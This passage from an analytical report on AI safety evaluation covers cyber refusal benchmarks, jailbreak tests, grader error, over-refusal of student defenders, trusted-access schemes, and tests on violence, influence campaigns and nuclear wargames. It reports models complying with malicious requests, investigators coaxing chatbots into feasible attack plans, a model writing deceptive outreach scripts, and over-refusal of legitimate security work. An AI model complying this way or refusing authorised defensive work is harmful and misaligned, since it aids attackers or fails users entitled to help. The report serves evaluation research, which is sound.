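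Anthropic also runs longer tests in which a Claude model plays a user who pursues a harmful aim over several turns. Reviewers who read the transcripts found that Mythos 5 was good at taking the whole conversation into account. This helped when a user tried to assemble a guide to evading detection through requests that each looked innocent. It partly addresses the problem of combined outputs that Glukhov and colleagues described, but only when the requests arrive in one conversation.

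### Malicious requests to coding agents

Anthropic tested its programming tool, Claude Code, with 61 malicious requests and 61 that the company considers acceptable, running each request ten times. The malicious ones include requests for malware, for code to flood a website with traffic, and for software that monitors people without their consent. The acceptable ones include requests to run network reconnaissance tools, test websites for vulnerabilities and analyse the output of a penetration test.

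| Model | Malicious requests refused (%) | Acceptable requests completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 95.41 | 91.12 |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24 | 94.84 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25 | 99.64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60 | 97.33 |

Mythos 5 almost always helped legitimate users, but it also complied with about one malicious request in ten, twice the rate of Opus 4.8. Anthropic left out Fable 5 because it wanted to measure the model's own behaviour, without classifiers that might intervene first. These figures are therefore among the more direct evidence about safety training in security work. They suggest that models relying on training alone still comply with a sizeable share of malicious requests, even without a clever jailbreak.

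The size of any difference in scores is uncertain because the test has only 61 requests. Running each one ten times shows how consistently a model treats it, but adds no new kinds of request. If a model goes from always refusing one request to always accepting it, its score moves by 1.6 points. Three such changes could account for the whole difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

Whether a request counts as "acceptable" also depends on policy. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, at least at first, so Fable 5 might well fail some of the requests in the right-hand column even when working as intended.

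In a separate test, Anthropic gave models 112 harmful tasks to carry out by operating a computer. The tasks covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5 refused 85.71 percent of them, compared with 93.75 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic found Mythos 5 somewhat more likely to go along with a task without fully considering the harm, for example by compiling information about individuals.

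### OpenAI's cyber jailbreak set

OpenAI's jailbreak set is a harder test. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of its cyber prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra's figure is not directly comparable to the 90.25 percent that Mythos 5 scored in Claude Code, because Astra was tested against prepared jailbreaks and Mythos 5 against plain malicious requests.

The improvement from Sol to Astra is far too large to be chance, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 53.9 to 64.1 for Sol and 88.4 to 94.4 for Astra. A more serious worry is that Astra might have learned to recognise the automated attackers used in its training. OpenAI therefore sensibly took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, but the published rate combines both halves. A model could reach 91.5 percent by refusing every prompt from the familiar attacker and 83 percent of those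 from the new one.

Cyber was Sol's best category and Astra's worst. On prompts about high-risk biology, refusals rose from 5.8 to 97.3 percent. One possible reason for the difference is that a developer can train a model to refuse nearly everything about dangerous pathogens without troubling many users, but can't do the same with exploits. The cyber prompts may also have differed in difficulty, since the attackers may not have done equally good work in each category.

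OpenAI later ran the jailbreak set on two cheaper models. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 percent of the cyber prompts, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, refused 87.5 percent. Luna scored below Sol in every other category. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The set has no harmless prompts that could test this.

### How prompts and graders move the score

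A tester can change these percentages considerably without changing the model, most simply by changing which prompts are in the set. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted an academic jailbreak test called StrongReject and removed the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. Suppose a model fails 20 of 1,000 prompts, a success rate of 98 percent. If the tester drops 800 prompts that every model passes, the same 20 failures give a success rate of 90 percent. The shorter test distinguishes models better, but neither percentage measures how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

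The reasoning setting used in a test also matters. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, because these account for the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe typical use, but an attacker can choose the setting at which the model is most capable, where the safety score may be higher or lower.

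A model's risk score also depends on which judge grades its answers. Knight and colleagues compared their judges with human experts using precision, the share of a judge's "yes" answers that the humans agreed with, and recall, the share of the humans' "yes" answers that the judge also gave. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of "yes" answers from the judge for each one from the humans. This ratio is 96.27 / 89.75, or about 1.07, for o3 and 91.19 / 92.90, or about 0.98, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If those ratios held for every model, a model that the human experts scored at 40 would get about 43 from o3 and 39 from Claude. The majority vote of all three judges would give it about 41.

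A grading error of a few points hardly matters when models range from 14 to 78, but it matters much more near the top of the scale. If a model gives harmful help in 10 of 1,000 replies, and the grader catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, the tester will report about 30 failures, two thirds of them false. This is one reason to be careful with small differences between scores of 97 or 98 percent. OpenAI traced some of the apparent errors of one GPT-5.2 model to the grader. Anthropic switched to a newer grader for the Claude Code test and warned that the results might differ slightly from those in earlier system cards.

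### What a fixed set can catch

Fixed sets are good at catching regressions, where a new version of a model loses something that the old one had. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives an example from biology. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers turned off. The variant rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, unlike earlier models in the same condition. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November, about three weeks after SecureBio first got access.

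Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused the requests all along, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. The case also shows why a refusal rate shouldn't be assumed to carry over from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 percent applies only to that model, and GPT-6.2 needs its own measurement. A perfect score after a repair doesn't prove that the repair is general, either. A developer that knows which test its model failed can fix that behaviour narrowly or broadly, and the model could pass the same test in both cases.

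Fixed sets also cover many topics and languages with little effort. A human red-teamer could not try 16 policy areas in seven languages every time a developer trains a new version. Because every model gets the same prompts, differences in scores at least reflect how the models handled those prompts, provided that the grader and settings were also the same.

### What it misses

A fixed set of requests doesn't test what happens when attackers change their approach after a request fails, as real attackers do. Before Fable 5's release, one of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on it, and the model complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, who were free to invent their own methods, found a jailbreak for such requests within a few hours. Someone who saw only the first result would badly overestimate the safeguards.

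Anthropic likewise warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Publishing a set makes this worse because developers can then train on it, deliberately or by accident. Knight and colleagues kept part of FORTRESS private for that reason.

Long tasks are another weak point of these tests. All the FORTRESS prompts are single messages, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may miss weaknesses that appear only over several turns. OpenAI has tried to get closer to real agentic work by building test environments from records of real cyber-related use. In these environments, the model has to act safely as well as answer safely, but someone still has to decide in advance where each task starts and what counts as harm.

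Most fixed sets also provide little evidence about whether a harmful answer would have worked. The FORTRESS rubrics are a serious attempt to judge this, but according to the paper, the red-teamers who wrote them were not specialists in building weapons or running criminal schemes. This is easier to judge in security, because a tester can run an exploit and see what happens. OpenAI did something like this for Astra when it tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. None of the jailbreaks produced a qualifying exploit. This result is better evidence than a count of refusals, but it covers only jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about.

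## Refusals that obstruct defenders

A refusal protects people only when the user meant harm. Testers usually invent harmless requests to estimate how often models refuse legitimate users. However, a defender has little time during an attack to choose reassuring words and may have to name the attacker's tools. Requests from real defensive work are better evidence, but researchers have published few of them.

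### Student teams under attack

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges, each with one request and one reply, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers work at Scale AI, the company behind FORTRESS. They treated every refusal as a mistake because the organisers had authorised the students' work.

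The models, all from 2024, refused 291 of 2,390 requests, or 12.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. The total appears to cover all three models. If so, each request went to only one model, and part of the difference in refusal rates comes from the requests. Students were refused most often when they asked for help with system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them), at 43.8 percent. The rate was 34.3 percent for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

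Campbell and colleagues also searched the requests for eleven words that attackers and defenders both use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused 30.5 percent of the requests that contained one of these words and 11.2 percent of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. But the published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word, accounting for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals had some other trigger.

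In a follow-up analysis, Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored each program by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The team concludes that models refuse requests because of their general resemblance to harmful ones, and that defenders can't avoid this by choosing different words.

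Models refused students more often when they stated their authorisation. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that included such a claim, such as being on the "blue team" (the defenders), and 11.6 percent of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them. When a language model rewrote the requests without the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent.

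That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers describe rewriting the refused requests, but if they retried only those, some would have been answered the second time by chance. The paper reports no control in which they retried the requests unchanged. The search for claims of authorisation was also loose, since it counted phrases such as "our network". The most striking figure, a 50 percent refusal rate for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, seems to come from about ten requests.

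### Limits of the competition data

The method of counting refusals may have distorted the comparisons and produced part of the 2.72-fold difference. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a set of phrases, which included "I can't help" but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A full and useful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain one of the last two. Such phrases are especially likely in answers about malware and exploits, where the reported refusal rates are high.

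Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. They judged 35 percent to be refusals, while the program had counted 50 percent, and they agreed with the program on 80 percent of the replies. These figures imply that the program wrongly counted 35 replies as refusals and missed five. Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper bounds, but the program counted only 12.2 percent of the full set as refusals, a much smaller share than in the sample. If its error rates were the same throughout, it wrongly counted about 102 of the 291 refusals in the full set and missed about 105 among the other 2,099 replies. These errors would nearly cancel, so the overall rate may be about right even though many replies were misclassified.

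One competition also can't show how often professionals meet refusals. Students in a timed contest may ask different questions from a bank's security staff, and in this data they had no chance to explain themselves in a second message. The set contains no requests from attackers, so it can't show how well the models distinguished attackers from defenders. It is also unclear how much the refusals hindered the teams. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but their results don't include this comparison.

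One study argues that refusals favour attackers, who can use models that have no safety training, and that the imbalance will grow as defenders hand work to autonomous agents. A person can rephrase a refused question, whereas an agent may leave a compromised machine unrepaired. This concern about agents is plausible, though the study didn't test any. Whether refusals favour attackers depends on how good the unrestricted models available to them are. If the restricted model is far better, refusals hinder attackers too.

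Safety training has also changed since 2024. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, without its classifiers, refused none of the harmless requests in the company's standard test, although few of those requests concern security. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model without cyber safeguards, was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify, the opposite of the fault Campbell and colleagues described. For defenders who use Anthropic's strongest models, classifiers are now probably a bigger obstacle than trained refusals.

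### Substance or stated intent

Campbell and colleagues want models to take intent and authorisation into account. Linder and colleagues, by contrast, would leave stated intent out of the decision. To build their framework, they had security experts rate requests on technical substance alone. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment, and added or redefined rating dimensions until they found no other obvious pairs.

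The five dimensions estimate how valuable a reply would be to attackers and defenders. The value to an attacker depends on how much harm an attack could do and how much the reply raises its chance of success. That increase depends on how much of the work the model does and how much expertise the attacker would otherwise need. The value to defenders depends on how much one reply improves security and how many people ask for such help. Technical complexity matters to both sides, since an expert answer can help an inexperienced defender as much as an inexperienced attacker.

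One of the framework's worked examples is a defensive request about DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The user asks the model to review a configuration file and, if performance would not suffer much, suggest a version that protects against forged records and forged email. If unsure, the model should report the tradeoffs.

| Dimension | What the experts estimated | Rating of the DNS request |
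|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Share of an attack that the reply would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | Harm if the user had an offensive purpose | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Expertise that the reply shows | Practitioner, about 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | Improvement in the user's security | Significant |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask | Quite uncommon |

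Linder and colleagues applied three sample policies to this request. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it refuses. The other two use all five dimensions and allow it. A second request, to stop a monitoring system from raising alarms about a certain range of addresses, has the same ratings for risk, complexity and frequency, but the model would do a little more of an attacker's work and the defensive benefit is only moderate. Only the most permissive policy allows this request.

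The example shows how a policy based on risk alone can lead a model to refuse plainly defensive work, since almost any important system could do harm if misused. The framework's ratings make the choice of policy explicit, but a developer still has to decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit.

If a model ignored claims of authorisation, a student who mentioned the blue team would get the same answer as one who didn't. That would remove the penalty Campbell and colleagues reported, but honest users would not benefit from having permission. Linder and colleagues treat a task's rarity as a weak sign of bad intent, but warn that many legitimate administrative tasks are rare too. A developer has to check authorisation outside the conversation to give it proper weight.

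### Rare attackers and frequent false alarms

Even with an agreed policy, the rarity of attackers could still make most blocks mistakes. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier flags 99 percent of malicious sessions and 1 percent of the rest. In a million sessions, it flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. The probability that a flagged session is malicious is therefore

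(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098,

or just under 1 percent. About 99 of every 100 flags fall on legitimate users.

Catching the one remaining attacker would barely change this. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of legitimate sessions, about 91 of every 100 flags would still be mistakes. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one legitimate session in 10,000.

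The result also depends on which sessions the classifier examines. If one in 100 were malicious, about half of the sessions flagged by the original classifier would be malicious. This is one reason to filter traffic in stages. Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, then passes whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a slower classifier. Attackers are presumably less rare in the traffic that reaches this second stage. But the probe can miss some of them, and most of the legitimate users whose traffic reaches the classifier are the security workers whom a mistaken block hurts most.

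A flag is therefore poor grounds for closing an account, but it can justify passing the request to a weaker model, as long as a legitimate user would lose little.

### How often deployed classifiers fire

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, that classifiers interrupt under 5 percent of sessions, is an average across all users and topics. The security firm CovertSwarm objected in *Claude Fable 5* that this average hides who is affected: "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." If one session in 25 were security work and the classifiers interrupted all of those sessions and no others, the average would be 4 percent and Anthropic's statement would still be true.

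Anthropic made the safeguards for its next Opus model less restrictive. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company said it expected the cyber classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than on Fable 5. Assuming similar users, that reduction would bring the rate of cyber interventions below 0.75 percent of sessions, even if every interruption on Fable 5 had concerned cybersecurity. According to the Opus 5 system card, the model uses the same cyber classifier as Fable 5, except that users can look for vulnerabilities in source code.

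Tests with the safeguards off suggest how much that exception helps defenders. In one, Anthropic asked models to find and exploit memory flaws in open-source software. Opus 4.8, which answered when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, found a flaw in 38.5 percent of the targets, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. A programmer diverted from Fable 5 while checking code could therefore lose about half the model's ability to find such flaws. Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4 percent of targets but achieved the most serious grade of exploit on only four, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Letting the public search for flaws with Opus 5 therefore gave defenders most of Mythos 5's ability to find them without its stronger exploitation skills.

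Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this approach "won't work for long". General improvements already brought Opus 5 close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and further general improvements may close the gap in exploiting them.

Fable 5.1 makes the same exception for source code, and its rate of cyber interventions falls between those of Fable 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic's figures put Fable 5.1 at about 40% of Fable 5's rate and Opus 5 at about 15%, though the company measured the two reductions differently. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its greater cyber abilities.

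To check for mistaken blocks, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. Anthropic's policy does not class penetration testing as purely defensive, so blocking a tester who has a signed contract is intended behavior and does not count as a false positive by this measure.

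### Checking the user

Trusted access is the developers' main answer to this problem. A request for an exploit is less likely to be malicious when it comes from a verified penetration tester than from an anonymous account, so the developer can refuse fewer requests from verified testers at the same level of risk.

OpenAI expanded its programme in April 2026 from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026). Approved users in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.4 trained for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who can use them. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still forbade trusted users to steal data, create malware or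 test systems without authorisation.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires more evidence for more dangerous work. For the lowest tier, an individual shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

A firm that wants the penetration-testing tier must also show that it does penetration testing. Recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability is enough. A small firm without either can supply a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with offensive-security certifications, and a recent client reference or redacted report. The organisation must confirm that it carries out background checks and that staff use devices it controls. Anthropic limits this tier to 75 users per organisation and aims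 to decide on applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

These checks establish who the users are and what work they normally do, but not whether a particular request concerns a system the user may attack. For that, Anthropic relies on in-house teams to confirm this themselves and on the records it normally keeps to investigate misuse. The company also warns that approved members may still meet refusals and classifier blocks during permitted work.

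### Exclusion, stolen accounts and insiders

Some legitimate defenders can't meet the requirements. An independent penetration tester can join only the lowest tier, which does not cover penetration testing. A security firm needs separate approval to use the programme for clients. An organisation that applies only after discovering an intruder may lose two days even if the review is on time. The students in the competition might have had the same difficulty, although the lowest tier covers much of their work.

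Some defenders are excluded for reasons that have little to do with competence. In October 2026, Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. These precautions may be reasonable for tools that can attack power grids, but they make a defender's access depend partly on its country and customers.

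Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI wants objective criteria that legitimate defenders of any size can meet. But the company first offered the more permissive model to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

Developers can also reach more defenders by giving them a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's own code and lists flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't instruct the scanning model to write an exploit. The service helps a company that wants to repair its software, but not a tester who has to prove that an attacker could get in. A detailed description of an unrepaired flaw could also help an attacker, so the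 service still depends on customers scanning only code they own.

Verified accounts are attractive to thieves because they have looser safeguards. For the lowest tier, Anthropic requires multi-factor login and tells organisations to replace API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a thief who copies a key can use it for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, the tier will no longer allow API keys and will require a login method that resists phishing. An intruder who controls an employee's computer may still be able to use a session the employee has already opened.

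Insiders are harder to stop, because an employee who turns to crime has passed the identity check honestly. Background checks can reveal a criminal record but can't predict a first offence. Limiting the number of users reduces the opportunities for misuse, and monitoring may reveal an attack on a system outside the team's normal work. Monitoring is more complicated when customers keep their own data. Some organisations are exempt from Anthropic's retention rules. Anthropic is also introducing a system in which eligible customers will store the records themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. A company may recognise misuse by its own staff sooner than Anthropic would, but if its managers are involved, they would be reviewing their own conduct.

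## Requests for help with planning attacks, influence campaigns and military action

A charity trying to raise voter turnout and someone trying to suppress it both need to know whom to reach, what worries them and which wording sounds natural to them. This information becomes dangerous only when combined with fake accounts and a dishonest purpose. Plans for violence also rely largely on facts about places, times and people that ordinary users look up every day. By contrast, a classifier can recognise working code for breaking into a server without knowing what the user wants it for.

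Glukhov and colleagues described how a user could combine permissible parts into a harmful whole. In planning, the parts are usually easy to find, and the work is in combining them. An attacker who asks the model for the whole plan reveals the purpose. The attacker can instead ask only for the parts, but must then do the planning alone. Many cases fall between these two, and the purpose becomes clear only gradually over a long conversation.

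The model's own refusals matter more for these requests than for cybersecurity requests, because none of the classifiers that Anthropic added for Fable 5 targets plans for a shooting or a covert political campaign. Those classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on frontier AI development.

### Anthropic's tests on violence and influence campaigns

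Before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic rewrote the violence prompts in its standard test. The new prompts put less weight on rhetoric, such as persuasive justifications for violence, and concentrate on practical help with planning and logistics for mass violence, which is closer to what an attacker would need.

Anthropic published no separate score for these prompts. They count toward the overall rate of harmless replies across 16 policy areas, which was 97.09 percent for Mythos 5. If the areas were equally large, a model could fail 46 percent of the violence prompts, pass everything else and still score 97 percent. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 did so badly, but the overall rate doesn't rule it out.

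The company's simulated conversations come closer to testing how a model handles requests that become harmful when combined. In one, the simulated user asked for each component of a covert influence campaign as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the user had already assembled through the earlier ones. In tests on violent extremism, it also took earlier messages into account when the simulated user tried to "start fresh" halfway through.

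This behaviour is desirable, but the evidence for it consists of examples that Anthropic's reviewers chose to describe. It also necessarily involves a delay, because a model that refuses the fifth request has already answered the first four. The reviewers noticed a related weakness in a conversation about conventional weapons, where Mythos 5 volunteered more technical detail than the opening question required, before the user's intent was clear. The material was easy to find elsewhere, and the model later withheld operational specifics.

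Mythos 5's handling of election requests depends heavily on how obvious the deception is. On a fixed set of 300 harmful election prompts, it gave no harmful replies, and it refused none of 300 harmless ones. But when a tester asked for voter outreach scripts that would seem to come from local residents, the model wrote them even though its reasoning included the possibility that this was deceptive. Campaigns often write scripts for volunteers, so the request looks ordinary unless one considers who will really be speaking. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app reduced the problem.

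Anthropic has also tested whether models can run influence campaigns as agents. It gives the model simulated social media accounts and asks it either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions within a country. The model also faces obstacles such as moderation. Anthropic runs each assignment nine times, three at each of three levels of obstruction, and scores the results against 70 criteria.

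To measure ability, the company tested a version of Mythos 5 with reduced safety training. It met 67.1 percent of the criteria in the voting scenario and 46.8 percent in the other. Opus 4.8, prepared in the same way, met 73.3 and 55.1 percent. The public models, which had full safety training, refused essentially from the first turn.

The gap between the two versions is good evidence that safety training keeps the model from using an ability it has. But the assignments openly violated Anthropic's policy, and a real campaign manager could describe the work as marketing or split it into smaller requests. Anthropic judged that the model could not yet run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight, and that it would still need substantial direction for many steps. A human director who understands the campaign is also best placed to disguise its parts.

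### Chatbots and would-be attackers

Outside testers found chatbots much more willing to help than Anthropic's overall figure suggests. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios of planned violence, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys. Their prompts included cues about the user's motives, such as racist remarks, so that a chatbot could infer the purpose.

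Eight of the ten chatbots tested helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time. Claude refused in 68 percent of responses and Snapchat's My AI in 54 percent, the news site SOFX reports. In one exchange, ChatGPT supplied maps of a high school campus to a user who had shown interest in school violence. Many parents want the same maps, so the answer was harmful only because of the rest of the conversation.

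Claude's 68 percent and Mythos 5's 97 percent measure different things. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, a later model, on requests that clearly broke its policy, and counted any harmless reply as a success. CCDH's testers left more for the chatbot to infer. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* also puts CCDH's sample at just over 700 responses, or about 70 per chatbot, which is small enough to give Claude's rate a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. Chance could explain Claude's lead over My AI, but not the gap between either of them and Perplexity. Gizmodo also called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour.

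The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested whether persistent users could get attack plans from chatbots. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The chatbots refused at first (IBTimes UK, 2026, *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*), but all four eventually produced plans that GAO considered feasible, each in under 12 hours. The 12-hour figure comes from GAO's own summary, which *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes in most detail.

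Four successes out of four is a bad result for trained refusals and for any other safeguards those services had in the spring. Each platform faced only one scenario, so the result doesn't give a failure rate, and GAO labelled its results with letters so that readers can't rank the companies. The result also doesn't show whether the services made their users more capable. A feasible plan matters more if its author could not have written one in the same 12 hours with a search engine.

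### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation in London, tried to measure that difference. Its pilot benchmark, published in July 2026, put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Every prompt was a single English message, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The testers compared the models' answers with what a competent person could collect from public sources in a similar time, and called the excess "uplift".

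According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. Models refused fully 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of responses, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, which early graders counted as a success.

The average applies only to the models tested, some of which are small. They include two open-weight models whose safety training third parties had removed, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, leaving those two out would lower the share of replies that were not full refusals from 43 to about 39 percent, so most of these replies would have come from models with their safety training intact. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and the organisation found no clear divide between open and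 closed models.

Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security and about planning with AI agents. Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation would produce this pattern if developers had trained mostly on the best-known dangers, though the benchmark provides no evidence about what was in the training data. The pattern also supports the concern about planning, since security habits and logistics look more like ordinary advice than bomb-making instructions do.

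In the most quoted finding, compliance rose from 17 percent when users said they wanted to cause harm to 42 percent when they said they were doing research, although the technical content of the request stayed the same. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that changes in stated intent defeat many guardrails. A model ought to refuse people who announce harmful intent more often, so the gap is less damning than it sounds, but an attacker can still claim to be doing research. Campbell and colleagues saw the opposite tendency in their competition data, where students who claimed authorisation were refused more often. The effect of a stated reason therefore seems to depend on the subject, the models and the reason it is compared with.

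The organisation released further results in October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models failed the organisation's terrorism safety test. That share depends on where the testers set the pass mark and can't be compared with the July figure, which was a third of responses.

### Plans are hard to grade

There is less public evidence on planning than on cybersecurity, partly because nobody can test an attack plan the way they can test an exploit. Experts have to judge whether a plan is feasible, and they may disagree. Anthropic's simulated social network is the closest substitute for a real test, but it can't show whether real voters would have stayed at home.

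Developers have also published less about determined attempts to get past these refusals. Anthropic reports how many attempts were made to get past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, how many hours outside testers spent and which tasks they completed, but for violence and influence campaigns it reports response rates and its reviewers' impressions. GAO's 12 hours is one of the few public measurements of effort, and it comes from only four tests, one per chatbot. The FORTRESS prompts on political violence and terrorism are all single messages.

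There is also little data on over-refusal, when models refuse legitimate requests such as questions about violence from event security managers, crisis negotiators and crime novelists. The rates published by CCDH and Tech Against Terrorism cover only harmful requests. Anthropic tests harmless requests too, but outside a few topics such as elections, it combines the results into one figure for all policy areas.

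### Advice in simulated crises

Military and diplomatic planning is a different case because the user may have lawful authority to use force. A staff officer preparing a strike needs the same kinds of help as a terrorist, including targets, timing and methods. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to the officer, but a government that uses a model also has to worry about the quality of its advice.

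Researchers have studied that advice by having models play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Those models are now outdated, and Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, criticises such studies for relying on single decisions or simplified payoffs that leave no room for reputation and learning.

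Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play longer games. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the Cold War. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw descriptions of them but no numbers ranking their severity. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more escalatory one to represent an accident.

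Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 percent of the games. That figure is easy to misread as the rate of nuclear use, which was lower but still high:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons (% of games) | Reached all-out nuclear war (% of games) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 14 |

The last column is based on three events. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

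GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. These percentages are consistent with one game out of six and eight out of eight, a striking contrast even in a small sample. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. Still, GPT-5.2 would have seemed almost passive if tested only in open-ended games.

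These simulations measure what models recommend, not whether their safeguards hold. Nobody tried to get past a refusal, and a model that launched a fictional missile was playing the game as instructed. A model could recommend restraint in every crisis and still help a persistent user plan a bombing, or it could recommend escalation but refuse to help that user. The tournament also had no human players, so it can't show whether people with the same roles and the same goal of winning would have been more careful.

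### Refusals of military users

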